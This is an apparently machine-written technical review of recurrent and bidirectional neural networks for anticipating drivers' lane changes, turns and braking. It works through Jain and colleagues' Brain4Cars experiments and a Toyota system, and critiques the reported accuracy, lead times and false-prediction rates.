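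To turn likelihoods into probabilities, Jain and colleagues assumed that all manoeuvres were equally common. Suppose the model for a left lane change gives the data four times the likelihood that the model for driving straight does, and the other models give it almost none. The left lane change then gets a probability of 80%. On a road where driving straight is 50 times as common as changing lanes to the left, the probability should be 4 ÷ (4 + 50), or about 7%, so the model's probabilities would be badly calibrated there.

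### Braking behind another car

In *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios*, Wang, Xi and Zhao (2018) trained a hidden Markov model for each of 49 drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used 72,166 stretches of everyday car-following.

The four features were the gap to the car ahead, the driver's own speed, the difference in speed between the two cars, and a "time to collision". The last normally means the gap divided by the closing speed, but Wang and colleagues divided the gap by the driver's own speed, which gives the time needed to reach the other car's current position. Training groups the recorded situations into ten overlapping clusters, which serve as the hidden states, and the model infers braking when its output passes 0.9.

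The model infers whether the driver is braking at that moment, so it provides no lead time. Once braking starts, the features also reflect the car's falling speed. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.4%, a recall of 83.4% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. Drivers had a foot on the brake only about 4.5% of the time, so a system that never inferred braking would be right about 95% of the time.

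The reported figures also contradict one another. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of braking and non-braking moments that the model gets right, so it must lie between them. With a recall of 83.4% and a false positive rate of 2.6%, it should be about 97%. For one driver the paper gives 87.9% for braking, 96.4% for not braking and an overall accuracy of 77.0%, which is impossible under its own definitions. Recall also rose with a higher threshold, although raising the threshold can only make the model infer braking less often. These results are weak evidence of how well the method works.

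The features also limit the method. All four describe the cars, so an attentive driver and one looking at a phone produce the same input at the same gap and speeds. The model can estimate what this driver usually does in that situation, but it has no direct evidence of what the driver is about to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that a warning system could compare the estimate with the position of the driver's foot.

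### Learned timing, hand-made features

The first recurrent networks for this task learned timing from data but still relied on hand-engineered features. Jain and colleagues' network takes the same inputs as their AIO-HMM, a head-motion histogram and road features. It learns how to carry evidence from one time step to the next and how to combine the cabin features with the road features.

| System | What researchers chose | What training set |
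|---|---|---|
| McCall and colleagues | 14 signals and a one-second window | Which numbers to keep and how to weight them |
| Kumar | Four features and a one-second window | The boundary between classes and the filter's probabilities |
| AIO-HMM | 15 features and which of them influence which | The hidden states and the links between them |
| Jain and colleagues' recurrent network | The same 15 features | What to remember and how to combine cabin and road |

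Better features raised F1 more than the change of model did. Moving from the AIO-HMM to this network added about 6 percentage points. A better face tracker, which also supplied three head-pose angles, then added another 8. The angles record where the head is pointing, which the histogram leaves out.

After other researchers had tried to learn road features from video, Kung and colleagues reintroduced hand-engineered ones. They describe the road with 28 numbers, 25 for the position, size and type of the five largest objects in view and three for lanes and intersections. A trained network finds the objects, but the researchers chose by hand which information to keep.

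As the previous section described, these numbers raised the accuracy of their recurrent network by 21 percentage points. A transformer, a newer kind of network that compares all moments in a clip directly, improved less, from 78.1% to 87.5%. Its accuracy on right turns fell slightly, from 86.0% to 83.8%, but the data includes only 55 right turns, so the difference is about one clip.

Adding road video had the opposite effect on the earlier network that learned its features directly from video, lowering its score from 83.1% with cabin video alone to 75.5%. For the cabin alone, learned features did better than Kung and colleagues' four numbers for head and gaze direction, which gave 78.1% at best. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways. A likely explanation for the drop is that a few hundred clips are too few for a network to learn what a lane is and why it matters,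 whereas a researcher can supply that information in a single number.

The road features also seem to help early on. Given only the first second of each clip, about five seconds before the manoeuvre, Kung and colleagues' models predicted the correct one of five manoeuvres in about 63% of cases. The network trained directly on video was correct in about 48%, and always answering "straight" would have been correct in 39%.

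## Recurrent networks that combine signals from the cabin and the road

Drivers look around at different times before a manoeuvre. *Car that Knows Before You Do* (Jain, Koppula and colleagues, 2015) describes the head movements before one left turn. The driver was looking straight ahead five seconds before the turn, left at three seconds, and right at two seconds, to check the crossing traffic. Another driver might look left five seconds before turning and then face the road while waiting for a gap. In the last second both drivers may be facing forward. The latest reading alone would not reveal their earlier glances, so a predictor needs a memory of those glances and their order.

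A hidden Markov model has a small memory, consisting of a probability for each of a few hidden states. A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a longer list of numbers from one time step to the next, and training determines what the numbers represent. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Driver Activity Anticipation via Sensory-Fusion Architecture* (2015), Jain, Singh and colleagues applied an RNN to the 15 hand-engineered features described in the previous section. The 2016 *Brain4Cars* paper reports the same results in more detail.

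### How a recurrent network carries a glance forward

At each time step t, the network combines the new features xₜ with its own output from the step before, hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + H hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and H are tables of weights and b is a list of constants, and training sets all three. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Because the weights are the same at every step, the network can process a clip of any length, and it responds to a leftward head movement in much the same way whenever it occurs. A support vector machine (SVM) needs training examples of the movement at every point in the clip to do the same.

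A second formula turns the memory into probabilities:

yₜ = softmax(S hₜ + d)

S and d are more trained weights and constants, which the network uses to score each possible manoeuvre. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. Suppose the scores are 2 for a left lane change, 1 for driving straight, 0 for a right lane change and −1 for each turn. The probability is then 62% for the left lane change and 23% for driving straight.

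For each weight, the training program calculates how much a small change would raise or lower the error (the gradient), then adjusts the weight to lower the error. To learn from a glance early in a clip, it has to work backwards from the error through every later step, and each step multiplies the gradient by another factor. In a network whose memory is a single number hₜ with weight u, the factor is u(1 − hₜ²). If the factor is about 0.5, five steps leave 3% of the original gradient. A five-second clip at 25 frames a second has 125 steps, which leave practically none of it. Because of this vanishing gradient problem, early glances barely affect training, however informative they are.

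### What the gates do

The long short-term memory (LSTM) unit reduces this problem by keeping a second list of numbers, the memory cell cₜ, and changing it mainly by addition. Jain and colleagues use this version:

iₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + V₁cₜ₋₁ + b₁)

fₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + V₂cₜ₋₁ + b₂)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + V₄cₜ + b₄)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. The forget gate, fₜ, sets how much of each stored number stays in the cell, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate, iₜ, sets how much new information enters. The output gate, oₜ, sets how much of the cell's content appears in the output hₜ, which goes to the rest of the network and back into the unit at the next step.

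Suppose one number in the cell has come to represent "the driver has looked left" and starts at 0. When the driver looks left, the new information is 0.9 and the input gate is at 0.8, so the number rises to 0.72. The driver then faces forward, and the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate at 0.95. The number falls to 0.65 after two steps and 0.56 after five. With the output gate at 0.9, the output is 0.51 after two steps and 0.46 after five, so a glance five steps ago counts almost as much as one two steps ago.

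A plain recurrent network can also hold a number for several steps, but its weights for doing so are fixed, so it preserves a meaningless nod just as well as a mirror check. The gates of an LSTM depend on the current features, so the unit can store the mirror check and ignore the nod. Gradients also shrink more slowly in an LSTM. Along the memory cell, each step multiplies the gradient by roughly the value of the forget gate, so five steps at 0.95 leave 77% of it, compared with 3% in the earlier example.

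This advantage may matter less here because Jain and colleagues add up their head features over 20 frames, which reduces five seconds of driving from 125 steps to about six. All of their recurrent networks use LSTM units, including the one they call "Simple-RNN", so their results do not show how much the gates contribute.

A longer memory also helps only if the earlier signals contain something useful. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, which concerns surrounding vehicles, compares three LSTM networks given one, two or three seconds of data. For lane changes up to three seconds ahead, their best accuracy was 94.1%, 95.7% and 95.2% respectively. For lane changes up to four seconds ahead, it was between 89.6% and 89.8% regardless of the length of the data. The networks received no data on the driver's head. A vehicle's movement three seconds ago may add little information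 beyond its current movement, whereas a glance can be informative long after it ends.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no separate memory cell and no output gate:

rₜ = σ(W₅xₜ + U₅hₜ₋₁ + b₅)

zₜ = σ(W₆xₜ + U₆hₜ₋₁ + b₆)

nₜ = tanh(W₇xₜ + U₇(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₇)

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ nₜ

Here zₜ sets the balance between the old memory and the new content nₜ, and rₜ sets how much of the old memory goes into nₜ. A GRU has fewer weights than an LSTM of the same size, which makes it quicker to train and can reduce overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern.

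### Two streams and a fusion layer

The simplest way to combine signals from the cabin and the road is to join their features into one list and feed it to one LSTM. Jain and colleagues found that this worked poorly, so they built a network with two LSTMs.

One LSTM receives the nine head-movement numbers. The other receives the six numbers on lanes, junctions and speed. Each produces 64 output numbers at every step, and a fusion layer combines the two sets:

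eₜ = tanh(F [hₜ(cabin), hₜ(road)] + g)

The square brackets mean the two lists are joined end to end, and F and g are again trained. The result is another 64 numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities for five maneuvers: left lane change, right lane change, left turn, right turn and driving straight.

A single number in the fusion layer can show whether two conditions hold at once. Suppose one cabin output is 0.8 after a leftward glance and 0 otherwise, and one road output is 0.8 when there is a lane on the left and 0 otherwise. If the fusion layer computes tanh(2 × cabin + 2 × road − 2.4), the result is 0.66 when both conditions hold and −0.66 when only one does. Other numbers in the layer could show whether a glance coincides with a junction ahead, which would suggest a turn. These weights are invented, and nobody assigned such meanings to the numbers in the real network.

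Only two of the six numbers in the road stream, the ones for neighbouring lanes, come from the road camera. Jain and colleagues also labelled the number of lanes and the car's own lane by hand for every event. Rong, Akata and Kasneci (2020), in *Driver Intention Anticipation Based on In-Cabin and Driving Scene Monitoring*, describe the road features in this line of work as manually encoded and say such encoding is not applicable in practice. A car on the road would need software to find the lanes, and the software's mistakes would affect the prediction.

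The network updates its five probabilities every 0.8 seconds, and the system predicts a lane change or a turn only when its probability is above the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the system would not yet predict the left lane change in the earlier example, which had a probability of 62%. If the score for that lane change rose from 2 to 3 at the next step while the other scores stayed the same, its probability would reach 82% and the system would predict it.

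The update takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on a graphics processor because the memory already summarises the earlier steps. These networks are still in use partly because they need little computation. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) compares its method of inferring driving intention with LSTMs and hidden Markov models, chosen partly because they need less computation than newer networks.

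### Training the network on unfinished clips

Jain and colleagues trained the network to output the coming manoeuvre at every step, whereas earlier researchers had trained only on complete run-ups. For a clip that ends in a left turn, the correct output is "left turn" from the first step to the last.

The usual error measure for one step is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the network assigns to the correct outcome. It is 0 when pₜ is 1, about 0.7 when pₜ is 0.5 and 2.3 when pₜ is 0.1. At the start of the clip, the driver may not have done anything informative yet. If every step counts equally, the network can reduce its error in the first second only by memorising accidental details of the training clips.

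Jain and colleagues therefore gave later steps more weight. Let the last step, T, have a weight of 1, and let each earlier step have the weight of the next one divided by e, which is about 2.718. One step before the end the weight is e⁻¹, two steps before the end it is e⁻², and at step t it is e^−(T−t). The error for a whole clip becomes

loss = −Σ e^−(T−t) log pₜ

where the sum runs over all the steps. For six steps, the weights are as follows.

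| Step | Time before the last step | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 seconds | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3.2 seconds | 0.018 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 2.4 seconds | 0.050 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1.6 seconds | 0.135 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 0.8 seconds | 0.368 | 23.3% |
| 6 | 0 seconds | 1.000 | 63.4% |

Jain and colleagues say this loss is meant to encourage early anticipation and to prevent overfitting at the start of the clip. The weights fit the second purpose much better than the first. A mistake at the last step adds 148 times as much to the loss as the same mistake at the first, and the last two steps carry 87% of the weight. Suppose one network assigns the correct manoeuvre a probability of 50% at each of the first three steps, another assigns it only 20%, and the two are equal afterwards. With equal weights, the second network's loss would be higher by 2.75. With the exponential weights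 it is higher by only 0.07, so the loss does little to encourage early anticipation.

Aliakbarian, Saleh and colleagues (2017), in *Encouraging LSTMs to Anticipate Actions Very Early*, make the same criticism. Their alternative loss penalizes a low probability for the correct action equally at every step, but penalizes a high probability for a wrong action lightly at first and more heavily as the clip goes on. They compared it with several other losses in the same network, using videos of 101 everyday and sporting actions. With their loss, the network was about as accurate after two frames as it was with the others, including a version of Jain and colleagues' loss, after 30 to 40 frames, roughly a second later.

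The test results may not carry over to driving. In those videos, a guitar or cricket bat in the first frame may be enough to identify the action. Five seconds before a lane change, there may be nothing to detect, so a loss that pushes the model to predict early could produce more false predictions.

### The recordings and the comparison

Jain and colleagues fitted cameras, a GPS receiver and a speed logger in the cars of ten drivers and asked them to drive as usual. Over two months the drivers covered 1,180 miles of city streets and freeways in two US states. The researchers marked 700 events in the recordings: 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 randomly chosen stretches of straight driving.

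They divided the events at random into five parts and tested each system on each part after training it on the other four. Clips from the same driver could therefore be in both the training and the test data. The table shows the results for all manoeuvres together. Every system except the one in the last row used the same features. The SVM and the AIO-HMM are Jain and colleagues' own, from the previous section.

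| System | Precision | Recall | Average lead time | False predictions on straight driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 43.7% | 37.7% | 1.20 s | 24.0% |
| AIO-HMM | 77.4% | 71.2% | 3.53 s | 30.7% |
| Plain LSTM (one list of features) | 78.0% | 71.1% | 3.15 s | 19.2% |
| Fused LSTM, equal loss weights | 82.2% | 75.9% | 3.75 s | 21.5% |
| Fused LSTM, exponential loss weights | 84.5% | 77.1% | 3.58 s | 27.7% |
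| The same, with better face tracking | 90.5% | 87.4% | 3.16 s | No figure |

The SVM's low scores support the argument that timing matters, but the SVM also had a harder task, because each example was a vector of 3,840 numbers and it had only about 560 events to learn from. Jain and colleagues expanded the recurrent networks' training data from 700 events to 2,250 by cutting random shorter sequences out of the clips. All the models used the same features, but the SVM and the AIO-HMM almost certainly trained without these extra sequences, since their scores are the same as in the paper that introduced the AIO-HMM.

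Despite the extra sequences and a more flexible memory, the plain LSTM did no better than the AIO-HMM on precision and recall, and its average lead time was 0.4 seconds shorter. Jain and colleagues attribute the fused network's advantage over the AIO-HMM to the LSTM's internal memory and its ability to capture long-term dependencies. The plain LSTM has both, so they cannot explain most of the gain by themselves.

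### How much came from fusion

Jain and colleagues also tested the systems on lane changes alone and on turns alone, with straight driving included each time. The next table gives F1 scores calculated from their average precision and recall.

| System | Lane changes | Turns | All manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIO-HMM | 81.4% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain LSTM | 85.7% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Fused LSTM, equal loss weights | 88.4% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
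| Fused LSTM, exponential loss weights | 87.1% | 81.8% | 80.6% |

Across all manoeuvres, the final network is 6.4 percentage points ahead of the AIO-HMM. Replacing the hidden Markov model with a plain LSTM accounts for 0.2 of these points, separating and fusing the two streams for 4.5, and changing the loss for 1.7.

For lane changes, the plain LSTM gained 4.3 points over the AIO-HMM, and fusion added another 2.7. For turns, the plain LSTM did worse than the AIO-HMM, but fusion more than made up the difference. This may be because turns depend more on combining a glance with the presence of a junction. However, there were only 131 turns, and the standard errors of precision and recall in that test were as high as 3.5 points. The exponential loss is the least certain improvement. It helped with turns but slightly hurt with lane changes, and its gain in recall for all manoeuvres was smaller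 than the standard error.

The fused network may also have done better partly because it was larger. Jain and colleagues report about 25,000 parameters for it, but the layer sizes they describe imply about 46,000. That is more than twice the roughly 21,000 that a single 64-unit LSTM would have with the joined features as input. A plain LSTM with as many parameters as the fused network would have separated the effect of size from that of fusion, but the comparison does not include one.

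A later network on the same recordings gives some independent evidence that fusion matters. *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a design with three streams, for head, gaze and road. The network combines head and gaze in a GRU before adding the road, and it reached an F1 score of 91.3%. When the researchers combined all three streams in one step, the result was marginally worse than that of Jain and colleagues' network, despite the extra gaze data. Removing gaze from the better design lowered performance by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the order of combination contributed more than the gaze data.

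*Structural-RNN* (2015), which presents a general method for building recurrent networks, reports precision of 78.0% and recall of 71.1% without its special connections, and 82.2% and 75.9% with them. These are the same results, including the lead times, as those for the plain LSTM and the fused LSTM with equal loss weights, so they are not a replication. The name "S-RNN" refers to the plain network in Jain and colleagues' papers and to the structured one in *Structural-RNN*.

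Later scores also come from fewer clips. Kung and colleagues counted 634 clips in the public release, although their counts for the five classes add up to 594, and Rong and colleagues found 585 with usable video from both cameras. Some later recurrent networks score higher on these recordings, and *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists one with an F1 of 93.6%, but small differences between such scores mean little.

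### Higher scores with less notice

The exponential loss did not make predictions earlier, so the results do not support the claim that it encourages early anticipation. Average lead time was 3.75 seconds with equal weights and 3.58 seconds with exponential weights. Jain and colleagues call these times comparable, which is fair for a system that makes a decision every 0.8 seconds.

A better face tracker, which also supplied the head-pose angles, had a larger effect. The points that the original tracker followed could change from one situation to the next. The new one followed 68 fixed landmarks and worked better in changing light. Precision rose to 90.5% and recall to 87.4%, but average lead time fell to 3.16 seconds. The abstract of the 2016 paper gives those two scores with a lead time of 3.5 seconds, but the paper's conclusion makes clear that this lead time belongs to the version with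 84.5% precision and 77.1% recall.

With the better tracker, the system probably predicted some manoeuvres later than it had before. The manoeuvres it had previously missed could also have lowered the average lead time, if they were hard cases that it recognised late, but they are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 3.58 to 3.16 seconds. Recall rose by 10.3 percentage points from 77.1%. If the original 77.1% still had an average lead time of 3.58 seconds, the additional 10.3% would need an average of roughly 0.02 seconds, so nearly all of them would have had to come at the last possible step.

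The shorter lead time may come from the threshold, which Jain and colleagues set separately for each system to get the highest F1 score. A higher threshold means waiting for stronger evidence. The team found that F1 changed little across a range of thresholds, so a carmaker could lower the threshold to gain time if it accepted more false predictions. Showing whether better tracking shortens lead time would require comparing the two versions at the same rate of false predictions.

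Jain and colleagues also mark the start of a lane change late, just before the wheel touches the lane marking. In the gentle lane change from the section on signals, the car has already been moving sideways for about 2.4 seconds by then. In the test on lane changes alone, the final network made its predictions an average of 3.4 seconds ahead, which in that gentle lane change would be only about a second before the car began to move sideways.

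### False predictions on straight driving

The final fused network gave a false prediction on 27.7% of the straight-driving events, an improvement on the AIO-HMM's 30.7% that Jain and colleagues point out. The plain LSTM had a rate of only 19.2%, however, and the fused network with equal loss weights had 21.5%. Among the recurrent networks, the one with the best F1 score also had the most false predictions. But in the test on lane changes alone, the final network had the lowest rate of any system, at 10.8%.

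These rates are based on only about 25 minutes of driving, the total length of the 295 straight-driving clips at about five seconds each. Jain and colleagues give no rate for the version with better face tracking, although the scores in the abstract come from that version.

The rate is also hard to reconcile with the reported precision of 84.5%. If 27.7% of the 295 straight clips produced a false prediction, there were about 82 false predictions. If the network correctly predicted 77.1% of the 405 manoeuvres, it made about 312 correct predictions. Even if it never confused one manoeuvre with another, only 312 of 394 predictions, or 79%, would be right. Jain and colleagues probably calculate precision for each of the four manoeuvres and then take the average, which gives rare turns as much weight as common lane changes. Most of the false predictions would then have to be lane changes. A driver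 hears every false alert, whichever manoeuvre it predicts, so the lower figure is more relevant for a warning system.

Jain and colleagues blame most of these false predictions on distraction, which can look like intent. If a driver turns to a passenger on the right and there is a lane on that side, the road stream cannot correct the error. Jain and colleagues do not give a count of such cases, and they treat detecting distraction as a separate, unsolved problem. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the system is most likely to be wrong about drivers who are not attending to the road.

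Jain and colleagues describe other reasons why the AIO-HMM missed manoeuvres. The original face tracker failed in 6% of manoeuvres because the light changed, and some of the later gain in recall probably came from fixing this. Drivers who remember where the other cars are may check with their eyes alone. Drivers in a lane reserved for turning tend to give few visible cues because they have no choice to make. A longer memory would not help in the last two cases, because the driver never made the head movement that the network would need to store.

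## Bidirectional networks that predict braking, lane changes and turns

The recurrent networks in the previous section read a clip in one direction, from the oldest reading to the newest. A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent network that reads the same clip from newest to oldest. The design worked well in speech recognition, where software can wait for the end of a recording and use later sounds to identify earlier ones. A driver assistance system can't wait that long, because it has to predict a lane change before it happens.

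Olabiyi and Martinson (2021) point out in *Efficient driver action prediction system based on temporal fusion of sensor data*, a Toyota patent filed in 2016, that the speech version needs adapting for this reason. In the car, their system gives both networks the same stored past data, which they read in different orders.

### Reading past data in both directions

The forward and backward networks both use only data recorded up to the present moment. If the system takes ten readings a second and keeps the latest 50, then ten seconds into a drive it holds the readings from seconds 5 to 10. The forward network processes them from oldest to newest, and the backward network processes them from newest to oldest. A tenth of a second later, the system adds a new reading and drops the oldest, and both networks start again.

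Number the readings in the window x₁ to x_T, where x_T is the newest. The two networks and their joint output are

hₜ(forward) = H(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁(forward) + b₁)

hₜ(backward) = H(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₊₁(backward) + b₂)

yₜ = F(S₁hₜ(forward) + S₂hₜ(backward) + d)

H is the calculation inside the recurrent unit, which can be a simple tanh or the full set of LSTM gates. F turns the result into probabilities. The forward network works like the ones in the previous section. The backward network has its own weights and combines each reading with its output for the next reading (t + 1).

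In a window of five readings, a driver might glance left at reading 2 and shift a hand on the wheel at reading 4. The forward network has processed only x₁ and x₂ when it reaches reading 2, so its output there can represent only the glance. By the time the backward network reaches the same reading, it has already processed x₅, x₄ and x₃. Its output can therefore represent a glance followed by a hand movement, which is better evidence of a lane change than a glance alone.

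However, the backward pass adds no new data. By the time it reaches reading 5, the forward network has also read the glance and the hand movement, and it could learn to connect them. Any benefit has to come from easier learning. The forward network must remember the oldest readings longest, while the backward network reads them last. A second network also adds weights, which can improve the score even if both networks read in the same direction.

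The backward network adds very little to the output at the newest reading, because it has processed only x_T by then. A useful design therefore has to combine outputs from the whole window. One way is attention, which gives each position a learned weight aₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted sum Σ aₜhₜ to the classifier. *Deep Learning with Attention Mechanism for Predicting Driver Intention at Intersection* (Girma, Amsalu and colleagues, 2020) combines a bidirectional LSTM with attention to predict whether a driver will go straight, stop, turn left or turn right. The input is vehicle data such as speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating), so the network has to base its prediction on how the car slows and begins to turn.

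### How the Toyota system labels and describes driving

Another way to collect the outputs is to stack a further recurrent network on top. *Driver Action Prediction Using Deep (Bidirectional) Recurrent Neural Network* (Olabiyi, Martinson and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind, developed at a Toyota research centre in California, that predicts braking as well as lane changes and turns.

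Jain and colleagues had marked the manoeuvres in their recordings by hand. The Toyota system does this automatically, with a separate recognition program that detects when an action begins from brake and accelerator pressure, steering angle and the car's distance from the lane markings. When the program detects braking, the system retrieves the stored readings from before that moment and adds them to the training data with the label "braking". In an example from the patent, a driver at constant speed slams on the brakes just after another vehicle turns in front of the car. The recognition program detects the braking, and the prediction network has to learn its connection to the other vehicle's turn. The patent suggests using simple thresholds, a support vector machine or a small neural network for recognition.

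Automatic labelling lets the network keep training in the car, on its own driver. But the labels are only as accurate as the recognition program, which Olabiyi and colleagues assume is correct without giving an error rate. If the program registers braking only once pedal pressure is high, it records the start late, which makes the lead time of every braking prediction look longer than it is. The program could also label an inattentive drift across the lane marking as a lane change, the confusion that McCall and colleagues criticised in earlier systems.

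The prediction network receives 50 numbers at each reading.

| Source | Numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| CAN bus | 8 | Brake and accelerator pressure, gear, steering angle, speed, acceleration, engine speed, elevation |
| Face camera | 9 | Head movement, in the same kind of histogram that Jain and colleagues used |
| Hand camera | 19 | Position and movement of the hands, including their position on the wheel |
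| Road camera | 12 | Neighbouring lanes, position in the lane, curvature, and the position and speed of other road users |
| GPS and map | 2 | Whether the car is approaching, at or leaving a junction or similar point, and the distance to the nearest intersection |

Each example covers five seconds at ten readings a second, with 50 numbers per reading, or 2,500 numbers in total. The map features mark the car as at a junction when it is within 40 metres of one, compared with 15 metres in Jain and colleagues' system. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car takes nearly three seconds to cover 40 metres and about one second to cover 15.

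Jain and colleagues gained most of their improvement by using separate LSTMs for cabin and road data. Olabiyi and colleagues found no benefit from this separation in their network, so both of their LSTMs receive all 50 numbers.

### Counting the weights

Each LSTM produces 64 numbers at each of the 50 positions. A GRU, also with 64 outputs, processes both sets together from the oldest position to the newest. It therefore receives the backward LSTM's outputs at the early positions, which reflect the most data from later in the sequence. A final layer turns the GRU's output into a prediction.

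An LSTM has four sets of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for the new content. Each set connects 64 units to the 50 features and to the unit's own 64 previous outputs, and adds 64 constants. Without the optional connections from the memory cell to the gates, this gives

4 × (64 × 50 + 64 × 64 + 64) = 29,440

weights, or 58,880 for the two LSTMs. The GRU has three sets, and its input is the 128 numbers from both LSTMs:

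3 × (64 × 128 + 64 × 64 + 64) = 37,056

The total is 95,936, or about 96,000, plus a small number in the final layer.

The data came from about 35 hours of driving by five people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Olabiyi and colleagues reduced the number of uneventful examples to bring it closer to the number of manoeuvres. They used 70% of the examples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those percentages.

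| Manoeuvre | Events | Uneventful examples | Training examples | Manoeuvres in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 1,033 | 1,550 | About 1,810 | About 155 |
| Turns | 533 | 404 | About 660 | About 80 |
| Lane changes | 234 | 188 | About 300 | About 35 |

Each type of manoeuvre has its own uneventful examples, which suggests that the researchers trained a separate network for each. If so, the braking network had about 50 weights for every training example and the lane-change network more than 300. Having so many weights leaves a lot of room for memorising the examples, but it doesn't prove that the networks did so, since the recurrent weights are reused at all 50 positions and each example contains 2,500 numbers. Olabiyi and colleagues found that much deeper networks overfitted the data, so they stopped at three recurrent units.

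### What the Toyota system predicted

Three seconds before braking, the system was about 80% accurate. It predicted 70% of braking events and had a false positive rate of 12%. These rates are consistent with the accuracy figure, since braking makes up 40% of the balanced examples and 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 88% is about 81%. Precision on these examples is also about 80%, but it would be lower in ordinary driving.

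With about 155 braking events in the test set, the 70% figure has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because all the events come from five drivers and the paper does not describe a test on drivers outside the training data.

To test the backward pass, Olabiyi and colleagues removed the backward LSTM and compared the two versions. The difference for braking in the model trained on all five drivers was slight and appeared only in the earliest predictions. The bidirectional version was clearly better for lane changes throughout the last five seconds, and better by a smaller margin for turns. Both versions predicted braking best and lane changes worst. The paper plots the lane-change and turn results but gives no numbers for them.

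Olabiyi and colleagues note that the backward pass seemed to help most with the manoeuvres that had the fewest examples. The type of manoeuvre might explain the pattern equally well. Before a lane change, the order of glances and hand movements may be informative, whereas braking often depends on what the car ahead is doing now. The pattern could also be due to chance, since each lane change in the test set accounts for about 3 percentage points of the share predicted.

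The two versions also differ in size, as Jain and colleagues' plain and fused networks did. Removing the backward LSTM eliminates its 29,440 weights and another 12,288 in the GRU, leaving about 54,000 of the original 96,000. The paper includes no forward-only network of the full size.

### Could the network have seen the future?

The test may have given the bidirectional network an advantage it would not have on the road. The paper defines each prediction as using the five seconds of readings up to the moment of prediction. A prediction made three seconds before braking should therefore use readings from eight to three seconds before the driver brakes.

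But the paper also describes a single five-second sequence for each example, and places the small gain for braking "at the beginning of the test sequence". If each sequence ended when braking began, and the researchers took the network's output at the point three seconds before the end, the backward LSTM would already have read those last three seconds, including any early pressure on the brake pedal. The forward-only version would not have, so the comparison would be unfair. Such a leak would produce a gain concentrated at the start of the sequence, where the backward LSTM has read the most later data.

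The paper's description fits either procedure. The patent adds to the doubt because it describes letting future sensor data influence the backward network's weights during training. If the test also used future data, the system could perform worse in the car, where the window always ends at the present. The simplest check would be to cut off each recording at the moment of prediction and run the network on what is left.

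### What the paper claims

According to the abstract, the system can accurately predict acceleration, braking, lane changes and turns five seconds ahead. The results contain no separate test of acceleration, and the only performance figures in the text are for braking at three seconds.

The comparison does not support the conclusion that the system performs better than the best existing one, meaning Jain and colleagues' network. The researchers compared their system with a version of the Toyota network that lacked the backward LSTM, had a GRU on top and did not process the cabin and the road separately. They also did not test their system on Jain and colleagues' recordings. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* lists it as tested on those recordings, with about 90% accuracy for turns and 80% for braking, but the original paper reports that turns were harder to predict than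 braking.

Brake and accelerator pressure are among the network's 50 input features, and the recognition program uses the same two signals to decide when braking starts. Three seconds before braking, the most useful pedal signal is probably the driver's foot easing off the accelerator, which is early evidence that the driver will brake. In the last fraction of a second, brake pressure may already be rising towards the level that counts as braking, and the network would then be recognising an action under way. Olabiyi and colleagues did not test the network without the pedal signals, so it's unclear how much the network learned from the road and the driver's hands and head.

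### A delay and a conditional random field

Jain and colleagues' recordings allow a rough comparison between forward-only and bidirectional networks from one line of research. The forward-only network, from *Driving maneuvers prediction based on cognition-driven and data-driven method* (Zhou, Ma and Dong, 2018), has one LSTM for the road and one for the cabin. Jain and colleagues' network has the same two parts, but the 2018 network combines each road reading with a cabin reading from slightly later, because drivers need time to see something and react to it.

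With a delay of 0.8 seconds, F1 was 91.2% and average lead time 3.30 seconds, compared with 88.9% and 3.16 seconds for Jain and colleagues' best network on the same features. Zhou and colleagues then tried delays from 0.52 to 1.00 seconds in steps of 0.04, and 0.84 seconds gave the best F1, 92.1%. They conclude that drivers' average perception and cognition time is about 0.84 seconds, which goes too far because the delay in their design also sets the interval between readings. Changing the delay therefore changes the network's data, and 0.84 seconds may simply be the interval that works best for the network. Choosing the best of 13 delays by their scores also somewhat inflates the final score.

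*Driving Behavior Prediction Considering Cognitive Prior and Driving Context* (2020) keeps the delay and adds a bidirectional LSTM and a conditional random field (CRF). A CRF chooses labels for a whole sequence together instead of one step at a time. It gives a sequence of labels y₁ to y_T the score

score(y) = Σ P(t, yₜ) + Σ A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

P is the LSTM's score for each label at each step, and A is a learned score for moving from one label to the next. The probability of a label sequence is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all possible sequences.

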